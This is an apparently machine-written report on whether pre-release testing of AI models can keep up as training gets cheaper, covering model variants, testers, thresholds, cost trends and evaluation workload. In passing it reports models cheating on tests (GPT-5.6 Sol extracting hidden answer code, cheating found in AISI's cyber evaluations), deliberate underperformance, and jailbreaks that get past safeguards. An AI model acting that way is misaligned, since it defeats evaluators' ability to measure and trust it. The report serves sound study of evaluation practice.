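# Can Pre-Release Testing Keep Up with a Rapid Spread of Near-Human AI Models?

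## Model variants, capability thresholds and testing before release

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before its developer releases it to users. Large developers test their own models, and government institutes and independent organisations also test some of them. The practice developed around a small number of companies that each release a major model every few months. Testers would find it harder to keep up if many developers could build models of roughly human ability at around the same time, since each model might need its own tests. How much harder depends partly on what counts as a new model.

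### Four kinds of variant

A modern AI model is a large mathematical function. Its *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Training* sets the weights. A program runs the model on many examples, measures the error in each output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Training a leading model from scratch takes a large data centre and a lot of money. Altering an existing model takes far less. *Fine-tuning* is a further, shorter round of training on a narrower set of examples, such as legal documents or computer code. *Distillation* trains one model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of another. *Quantisation* stores each weight with less precision, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware but loses some accuracy. *Merging* combines the weights of two or more models that share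 a design, in the simplest case by averaging them, and needs no training.

A *variant* is any model that differs from an existing one in design, training, weights or compression. For testing purposes, variants fall into four kinds.

Models with new designs that are trained from scratch share no weights with any earlier model. Testers start with the least evidence about these models, because they can use results from older models to decide what to look for but not to draw conclusions about the new one.

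Successive versions from one developer are harder to classify. Anthropic followed Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the newer model as considerably cheaper and faster, and better suited to long or complex tasks. Outsiders usually cannot tell from a version number how much the model was retrained, so they do not know how many of the old test results still apply.

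Derivatives, also called forks, are models made by modifying the weights of an existing model, the *base model*. Anyone with modest hardware can make one from an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and public repositories already hold very many derivatives. The most capable models are not open-weight, but open-weight models reach similar capability after a short delay. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months before. A smaller model trained by distillation counts as a new design if it starts from fresh weights, even though much of its ability comes from the model it imitates. If it starts from an open-weight model, it is a derivative of that model.

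The last kind of variant is the same weights run with different tools or settings. This stretches the word "variant", since the model itself is unchanged, but it belongs on the list because the measured ability can change enormously. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common bug in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory). A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new *scaffold*, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might depend less on scaffolds, but they called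 this prediction very uncertain.

### Who tests, and what a threshold triggers

When a model's training ends, its developers do not fully know what it can do, so they need these tests. A *full evaluation* is the complete set of automated tests, agent tasks and expert probing that testers apply to one model. In an agent task, the model works through many steps with tools, as a programmer would, instead of answering a single question. A *screening test* uses fewer resources and is less accurate, but it helps testers decide which models should get a full evaluation. Both depend on *elicitation*, the work of prompting, equipping or training a model so that a test shows its real ability. The Naptime result is an example of better elicitation.

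Most testing happens inside AI companies. Pillay (2024) reported in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* that virtually all the major companies "red-team" their models before release, systematically trying to draw out harmful behaviour or get past the safeguards. Marius Hobbhahn, who directs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Pillay that companies have a perverse incentive in this work because they benefit from finding fewer problems.

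Governments also test models. In 2024 the US and British AI safety institutes jointly examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. In most cases the American team got round the built-in safeguards it tried. The US body is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department. Its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised doubts about its independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). American testing is also voluntary. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). A month later it had not published the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

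Developers largely set the terms on which independent evaluators work. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, OpenAI gave it generous access, including to a version without guardrails and to the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. More outside scrutiny may be coming. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

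A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator judges that a model needs stronger testing or safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made voluntary commitments to hold back a model, or to reduce the possible harm, if evaluations find particularly dangerous abilities. In practice, a developer tests for an easier "precursor" ability, such as finding simple software flaws, and treats success as a warning that a more dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended systems, may not be far off. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody has shown the gap between the two to be reliably wide. A dangerous ability could appear at the same time as its precursor, or between scheduled tests.

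Thresholds also limit how much testing is needed. A model clearly below a threshold needs only a screening test, so the number of full evaluations depends on how many new models are near or above the threshold.

### How close current models come to human ability

A *near-human model* performs most intellectual tasks at about the level of a skilled person, with uneven strengths. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model should have a 50% chance of completing. It measures how hard a task is, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works unattended for two hours. By this measure, the best models are near-human at well-specified software work. The strongest models have begun to exceed what METR's tasks can reliably measure.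 When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure as they grew.

Models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. The best models met 65% of the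 requirements on average, which would still not be acceptable from a human employee. A few weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the next generation also fell short. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the time-horizon charts mislead. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's data are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) sets the standard at matching most human experts in most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there. That seems right, since the models have reached this level in some kinds of work and not in others. Thresholds for hacking or biology concern particular abilities, so a model can cross one long before it could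 do a person's whole job.

### Three ways testing can fail

Worries about testing often run together three failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

A developer may release a model untested. This is probably rare at the largest companies and much more common among small developers and people who modify open-weight models. Outside testing has gaps even for the largest companies' models. METR warns that its capacity is limited and that it may skip some releases. In 2026, its list of recent models without a time-horizon estimate included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Their developers may well have tested them thoroughly, but the public had no METR estimate to compare with the companies' own accounts.

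Testers may also examine a model too shallowly. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that none of the public models METR had tried could solve, and METR had too few hard tasks ready to set the bound. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. It said a more confident judgement would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

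Barnett and Thiergart argue that no amount of effort closes this gap completely. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may still have it. The point is sound in principle, but it matters less for some risks than for others. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that, for misuse by people, testers need only be better than the likely attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. That is a realistic aim against amateurs, but it is harder against a state, and harder still if the model deliberately underperforms. Misbehaviour during a test can also spoil the result. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had run in the same test set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's time horizon estimate depended heavily on how it treated such attempts, so even a test with good access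 and many tasks failed to produce a firm number.

An accurate test result may no longer apply if the model changes after the test. The developer may update it, someone may fine-tune a downloaded copy, or someone may build a better scaffold. Testers often have to rely on an *inherited result*, a test result for one model that they assume holds for a variant without repeating the test. This can be reasonable for a lightly compressed copy, which will probably have much the same abilities as its base model. But a copy fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests plainly lacks the original's safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers knows when the model changes and can test it again. Once the weights are public, nobody can do that for every copy.

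Reducing one of these failures can make another worse. If a fixed team of testers covers twice as many models, it has half as long for each, so fewer models go untested but more are tested shallowly. Even the most thorough test on release day doesn't protect against a modification made a week later.

### When arrivals outrun tests

If training a model at a capability threshold becomes cheap, will the number of models that need testing outgrow the capacity to test them? Suppose that *n* new variants appear each month, that a share *s* of them needs a full evaluation, and that testers can complete *c* full evaluations a month (the *evaluation throughput*). Whenever *n* × *s* is greater than *c*, a backlog grows by *n* × *s* − *c* a month. With invented figures of 200 variants a month, a share of one in ten and a throughput of 12, the backlog grows by eight a month and reaches 96 after a year.

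Cheap training would raise both *n* and *s*. At present most variants are probably too weak to come near a threshold, which keeps *s* small however many people upload. If developers could train a model at the threshold on an ordinary budget, more developers would build models and a larger share of those models would need full evaluations. With ten times as many variants and five times the share, the demand for full evaluations would be fifty times as high. Good screening tests and sound inherited results would lower *s* without requiring developers to build fewer models.

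The concern about testing capacity depends heavily on near-human models spreading quickly, which is uncertain. The cost of reaching any given level of ability has been falling, but we can't infer from that alone how soon after the first near-human models many other developers could afford to build one, or how many would want to. A testing backlog also wouldn't necessarily delay releases, because where testing is voluntary, a developer can release its model without waiting for a test.

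## How falling training costs multiply developers and models

The number of models that need testing depends partly on how many developers can afford to train one that reaches a capability threshold. The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls over time, sometimes very quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from these examples and builds a simple model of which developers can train which models, and when.

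### From investment to performance

A developer invests *i* dollars in *compute*, the arithmetic operations that a training run uses. The hardware available at the time determines how many operations, *b*, the money buys, so *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*). The training methods determine the performance, *p*, that those operations produce, so *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Performance means something directly measurable, such as how accurately a language model predicts text it has not seen. Combining the two steps gives *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

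Both functions improve over time because engineers design chips that do more operations per dollar and researchers find methods that need fewer operations. The investment needed to reach a given performance *p* therefore falls, and more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. Each developer can also train a better model than before with the same investment *i*, which they call the *performance effect*.

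A hypothetical example shows how the effects interact. A large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual are all waiting for "Capability X", which appears once a model's performance passes a certain level. The large investor gets it first, the company some time later and the individual last. By then the large investor's model is far past that level and may have other capabilities that nobody else can reproduce, so the investor can stay ahead even as Capability X spreads.

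The spread of capabilities across developers matters more for testing than how far ahead the leader is. A threshold for dangerous hacking ability, for example, stays fixed while one developer after another passes it, and the leader's advantage does not reduce the number of models above it.

Pilz and colleagues point out that the basic model's assumptions are not quite true. It assumes that budgets stay constant, but AI companies' investments rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. It assumes that everyone benefits equally from new methods, but the leading companies increasingly keep theirs secret. It also assumes that developers only have the models they train themselves, but some companies publish their weights, which lets others skip the cost of training.

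### What a $500 million training run costs later

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Suppose better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. The cost of reaching that level would then fall by a factor of 1.49 × 3 = 4.47 a year. A training run that costs $500 million today would cost about $112 million after one year, $25 million after two and $5.6 million after three. With better chips alone, it would cost $151 million after three years.

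Most of the fall in training costs therefore comes from better algorithms, and their rate of improvement is by far the less certain of the two. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (chips alone) | $336 million | $225 million | $151 million |
| 1.3 times | $258 million | $133 million | $69 million |
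| 3 times | $112 million | $25 million | $5.6 million |
| 10 times | $34 million | $2.3 million | $0.15 million |

After three years, the costs in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of a thousand. Only large companies could repeat the run at the top row's cost, but a university department could afford it at the bottom row's.

The chip figure is firmer, although it is an average over an uneven period. Epoch AI calculated it from the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and put the yearly growth between 36% and 66% with 90% confidence. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

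### The dispute over algorithms

The threefold rate is a common estimate for *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Epoch AI adds that the rate would be higher if it included improvements to later stages of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, from a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, reports estimates from three to 60 times.

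Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. One approach fits a curve to many models and infers how much of their improvement came from better methods. Another finds the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute and tracks how that minimum falls over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used the second approach to check its main results and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of between two and 400 a year, with a median of about ten, but the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the same kind of comparison gives a yearly factor of about 16 using the median across ability levels, and nearly 60 using a weighted average.

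Such comparisons can be unreliable, even with Epoch's own data. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months later. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, they scored 150 and 148, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. At that pace, the compute needed to match a given model would fall well over a hundredfold in a year, which is hard to believe. Perhaps GPT-5 used more compute than it needed to, or Kimi K2.5 learned from other models' outputs. Newer models also tend to do more computation when they answer, which moves some of the cost from training to use.

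Others think even the threefold rate is misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the estimated efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes. Developers replaced an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and later corrected how they divided compute between model size and training data. Both changes save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. If that is right, a developer with a small budget gets less than the average gain from them, and falling costs widen access less than in the worked example.

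*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author claims no expertise in training language models, estimates that apart from those two changes, core algorithms improve by about 30% a year. The post also compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a project that matched its performance seven years later for $73. The cost fell 600-fold, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The post roughly attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware, five to learning algorithms, two and a half to tuning the software to the hardware, and eight to better training data. At that overall pace, the $500 million run would cost about $32 million after three years instead of $5.6 million.

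For counting developers, it doesn't matter whether a saving comes from a better algorithm or better data, so 30% a year is too low. Followers can also train on the outputs of leading models, and they know from the start that the goal is achievable, so they should catch up faster than the frontier advances. Threefold therefore seems a reasonable assumption, and perhaps a cautious one, but the evidence for tenfold or more comes from few models and very noisy compute estimates.

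People often quote the price of running a model in the same debate, but it is separate from the cost of training one. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance was falling five- to tenfold a year, with about a threefold improvement from algorithms. That makes a finished model cheaper to use, but it does not show how many developers could train one.

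### Specialised chips

A new type of chip could also make training costs fall suddenly. If costs fall 4.47-fold a year, a tenfold fall takes log 10 ÷ log 4.47 ≈ 1.54 years. A chip that cut costs to a tenth overnight would therefore bring every date in the worked example forward by about 18 months, and costs would then keep falling at the old pace. Ordinary chip improvements alone would take nearly six years to cut costs by the same amount.

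The chips on sale by the end of 2025 fell short of that. Epoch AI compares them with Nvidia's H100, which accounted for most of the spending in 2023 and 2024. Per dollar, Nvidia's newer GB300 delivers 2.3 times the H100's performance, Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 times and Google's TPU v6e 5.9 times. The last two figures are inflated, because Epoch AI uses what Amazon and Google pay their manufacturing partners and leaves out the margin they charge outside customers. All the figures assume chips run at the peak speeds on their specification sheets, which they rarely do.

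All three of these chips can train models as well as run them. So can the wafer-sized processors from Cerebras, which Epoch's comparison omits. Groq's chips and Amazon's Inferentia only run finished models, but such chips can still handle the parts of training that involve running a model. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones, so generating the attempts takes much of the computing. Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones. The hardware for this work is improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while overall computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

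Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that specialised hardware features, such as support for the less precise numbers that neural networks tolerate well, have already improved performance per dollar by up to ten times. Developers cannot keep repeating this gain, because precision can be reduced only so far. And a company that designs a much better chip may keep it for itself or charge nearly as much as its rivals do, in which case other developers would save little. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs directly to outside customers, which should spread the benefit somewhat.

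### How many developers could pay

When the price of a training run falls, the number of new developers depends on how many organisations have budgets between the new price and the old one. Suppose the number able to spend at least *x* dollars on a run is proportional to *x*^(−α). Cutting the price by a factor of *k* then multiplies the number that can afford a run by *k*^α. A tenfold cut multiplies it by about three if α is 0.5, by ten if α is 1, and by a hundred if α is 2.

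A few published figures show that real budgets are less regular than this formula. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including roughly $500 million on the final training runs of released models. The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed much smaller budgets of $216 million and $141 million, each for a one-year period ending in 2025. Denain and Wu's estimates of the share spent on final runs imply that Z.ai spent about $27 million on them and MiniMax about $32 million.

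In the worked example, the cost of the $500 million run falls to that range in just under two years. Neither company could have afforded the run after one year, when it still cost $112 million, but both could have by the end of the second. New developers may therefore arrive in clusters, with little warning the year before. However, either company would have had to put a year's spending on final runs into a single model, so this is close to the earliest they could have done it on those budgets.

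Many more organisations have chips than train leading models. Most of the world's AI compute is outside the frontier labs, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026). You (2026) expects that Anthropic and OpenAI may rapidly increase their share over the next few years, which would leave a smaller share for everyone else.

### How soon others have caught up

How quickly developers have reproduced leading models is better evidence than any cost formula. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months, so the gap has widened slightly.

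Results for hacking are similar. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated networks that a model had to break into step by step. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, but it was nearly seven months behind on the simulated attacks. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025. It warned that the result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the larger jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In October, the gap on Epoch's cybersecurity measure was six or seven months.

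These lags describe the fastest follower, but testers also need to know how many followers there are. By the end of April 2026, less than nine months after GPT-5 came out, Epoch's data show six other companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai) with a model that scored at least as high on the index or fell short by less than a tenth of a point. This count is rough, because the scores have margins of error of several points. Still, the companies are all well funded, and there are far fewer of them than one might expect from the cost trend alone.

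### The hardware overhang argument

An older argument implies a much more sudden spread. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. Owners could switch their computers to the new software immediately, so there would probably be many powerful systems soon after the first.

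It was hard to tell whether such an overhang existed, because nobody knew how much computing power human-level ability would need. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, combined published estimates of the brain's computing power with hardware prices and got a cost between $3 an hour and $1 trillion an hour. If the low figure was right, hardware was already cheap enough and only the software was missing.

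Chess is a clear example, in hindsight, of hardware being ready before the software. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern chess program Stockfish plays at the same level on an ordinary PC from 1994, so a PC could have played that well three years before the match if anyone had known how to write the program. However, chess programs based on neural networks do worse on slow hardware, and today's AI models are neural networks.

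*Taboo "compute overhang"* says that researchers use the term in several conflicting ways. The difference matters for testing. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) argues that the hardware used to train a human-level language model could run on the order of a million copies of it. Those copies could do an enormous amount of work, and perhaps harm, but they would not each need a full evaluation because they would all have the same weights. A backlog of variants to test would require an overhang in *training* hardware, meaning enough existing chips to train many different models as soon as the method became known.

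By that standard there is already a large overhang, at least on paper. An H100 running at a quarter of its peak speed would need about 6.5 million hours to supply the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Kimi K2.5, so around 3,000 of them could do it in three months. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of two million H100s, enough for more than 600 such runs at once. But the chips are already in use. According to *The Epoch Brief* of June 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Anyone who wanted to divert chips to training would have to outbid the companies that use them to serve customers.

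Some people have argued that the overhang is a reason to develop AI faster, so that the most capable systems always use much of the available hardware and progress stays gradual. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects this argument, partly because intelligence probably has threshold effects, so small improvements could bring a large change in ability even without a backlog of hardware.

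### Where the savings go

Cheaper training leads to more models only if developers spend the savings on training more of them, and the largest companies have used the savings to train bigger models. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in leading training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of those runs has grown 3.5-fold a year. Better chips would explain roughly all of the difference, since a 1.49-fold annual gain in compute per dollar would turn 3.5-fold growth in spending into about 5.2-fold growth in compute. So the companies put everything they saved from better chips into larger runs and also greatly increased their spending.

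When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model at unusually low cost, many commentators expected demand for chips to fall. Epoch AI argued that spending would rise, because a method that also works at large scale makes the largest training runs more worthwhile. It made an exception for distillation, which mostly helps companies behind the leaders. It also acknowledged that spending might not keep growing. Computing's share of the American economy rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then stopped growing. If the AI market became saturated in the same way, leading companies would have less reason to put the savings from cheaper training into ever larger models.

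This objection is strong for the leading companies and weaker for a developer with $25 million, who cannot afford a record-breaking run anyway. But such a developer still has a reason not to train from scratch, because modifying an open-weight model costs far less. The reasons to train from scratch anyway, such as wanting national control over a model or a design for an unusual purpose, apply to fewer organisations. Cheap training could therefore create many *potential* developers of new designs while most of them keep making derivatives.

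The hardware trend could also slow. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the main limits on AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which connects the memory to the processor. Epoch's series on performance per dollar ends in 2025, so it doesn't show how later shortages have affected prices. If memory makes up a larger share of each chip's price, faster processors will lower the cost of training by less than the trend suggests.

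The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu found that it accounted for about 10% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, unreleased models and other research. At those ratios, a developer whose final run costs $25 million would need a total research compute budget of between about $110 million and $260 million. A follower should in theory need fewer experiments, because it can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, and so does Anthropic's report that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The budget estimates leave out salaries and the cost of data. The leading companies can hire many of the best researchers,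 and they publish less than they used to about how they train their models.

Researchers also disagree about whether large investors will keep their lead. Pilz and colleagues expect them to, unless performance reaches a ceiling beyond which improvement is of little practical use. Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson make the opposing case, summarised in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026). They compared a leading model whose training budget grows 3.6 times a year with a "meek" model whose budget stays at $1,000. The leading model pulls far ahead at first. But each further dollar improves its predictions by less, while better chips and algorithms keep helping both models, so the gap eventually shrinks. The researchers are less sure that this holds for models trained on synthetic data, which may learn skills that humans lack.

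In both accounts, more developers pass any fixed threshold, but testers get different amounts of warning. As long as large investors keep a clear lead, a dangerous ability probably appears first in one of a few companies' models, and testers have some months to study it before other developers reach it. For hacking, that period is four to seven months by AISI's measurements. If low-budget models converge on the leaders, the period shrinks, and testers would have to look for new dangers in many more developers' models at the same time.

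## What a full evaluation involves and what limits the number done

The months between a leading model and its first rivals help testers only if they can finish a full evaluation in that time. Part of the work is running software, which goes faster with more computers. The rest needs specialists, who are scarce and can study only one model at a time.

### One model, from access to report

When an outside evaluator learns that a developer will release a new model in four weeks, most of the evaluator's work should already be done. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) suggests that running the tests may be only about a tenth of the total effort and cost, because one good set of tests can take a small research team several months to build. AISI spent thousands of staff hours building its own. An evaluator can reuse the same tests on every new model, so building them doesn't directly limit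 how many models it can cover, but tests need replacing as models improve. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described the price of one replacement in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). A client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, built on unpublished software flaws. Canal would have to buy the flaws on the exploit market at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

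An evaluator first needs access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels. With *black-box* access, evaluators send the model requests and read its outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some of the numbers inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, which makes measurements less noisy. *White-box* access lets evaluators see all the model's internal workings and fine-tune it. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, but AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) asks for a "helpful-only" version of the model (one not trained to refuse harmful requests), the ability to switch safeguards off, and regular talks with the developer's own testers. Without these, an evaluator may mistake a refusal for a lack of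 ability. According to Charnock and colleagues, the two main obstacles to wider access are the demands on the developer's staff and the risk of leaks.

The next step is elicitation. AISI tunes the prompts, tools and scaffold on different tasks from the ones it scores, because tuning on the scored tasks would inflate the result. People do much of this work, and it has no clear stopping point. Apollo Research points out that evaluators have no principled way to measure how hard they tried, so they tend to cut elicitation to fit the time available.

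The automated tests are the easiest part to speed up. They include multiple-choice questions and open-ended ones with many acceptable answers, according to a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. At AISI, language models grade the open-ended answers against marking schemes written by experts, and staff check a sample of those grades against human scores. Once the tests and grading work, an evaluator with twice the computing capacity can finish them in about half the time.

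Long agent tasks also run on computers, but a single attempt can last many hours. AISI often uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a target system and find a hidden piece of text. A program can score the result, but people still have to read many of the records. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a success obtained by cheating is weak evidence of hacking skill. People also have to check failures, because a broken tool or a faulty test environment can stop a capable model from succeeding.

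Expert probing depends almost entirely on people. Biologists or security specialists work through a set scenario with the model, or pursue a broad goal to see how much the model can help. This takes so much effort that AISI usually tries each scenario only once. A *human uplift study*, which is slower still, compares people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. The evaluator has to recruit participants and design a task that is informative but not harmful. AISI considers it impractical to run such studies for every area of concern.

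The evaluator also tests the safeguards by trying to get round them, which takes longer now that developers have improved them. Computer Weekly reported that AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of request, but needed several hours for later generations of models. Automation can save some of that time, and in February 2026 AISI introduced a technique that generates such jailbreaks automatically.

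Finally, the evaluator compares the results with those of people and earlier models, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and writes a report. AISI saves time here by drafting and reviewing the experiments and the form of the report before it receives the model. The judgement is harder to prepare in advance. Apollo Research, for example, found it difficult to turn striking results from OpenAI's o1-preview into clear conclusions or concrete advice for the developer.

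AISI's 2024 article gives rough durations for three depths of testing. A light, automated round takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A standard round adds manual elicitation and some expert probing, and its tests take one to two weeks. An elevated round, with full expert probing and possibly an uplift study, takes several weeks. A worrying or surprising result in one round triggers the next. AISI described this arrangement as an ideal it was still working towards, and the durations are two years old. Still, they show that four weeks is a reasonable allowance for a serious evaluation and that a model with alarming results could easily need more.

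### What the runs cost

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, which promotes the sharing of evaluation data, gives the most detailed public figures on evaluation costs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs covering nine models on nine benchmarks, or less than $2 a run and about $4,400 a model.

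Those runs covered each combination of model and benchmark once. Agents' results vary a lot between attempts, so a single run can be misleading. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60% for a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Repeating all the runs eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 a model.

Repeats also matter when an ability is dangerous, because an attacker may need only one success. If a model has a 10% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, an evaluator who runs the test once has a 90% chance of missing the ability. Eight independent attempts reduce that chance only to 0.9⁸, or 43%.

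Harder tasks cost more to run. PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning research papers from scratch, and one run costs about $9,500. Roughly $8,000 of that pays for the agent's use of a model, and most of the rest pays for grading. Eight runs would cost more than $75,000 per agent. The scaffold also affects cost greatly. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. Evaluators can drastically shorten question-and-answer benchmarks without changing how models rank, but they can't shorten agent benchmarks nearly as much.

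These sums are minor for a company that spends $50 million on training, but they matter to university groups and journalists, and might matter to the low-budget developers that cheaper training would bring in. If the cost of a $500 million training run fell to $5.6 million in three years, testing at $36,000 would add less than 1% to it. If algorithms improved tenfold a year and the run fell to $150,000, the same tests would add nearly a quarter. The nine benchmarks are only the automated part of an evaluation and don't include biologists, safeguard testers or uplift studies.

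### Small compute budgets hide ability

The cost of an agent run depends on when the evaluator stops it. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model can use on each task. A model with a higher cap can reason for longer, check its work and recover from mistakes. The computing power a trained model uses while it works is called *test-time compute*.

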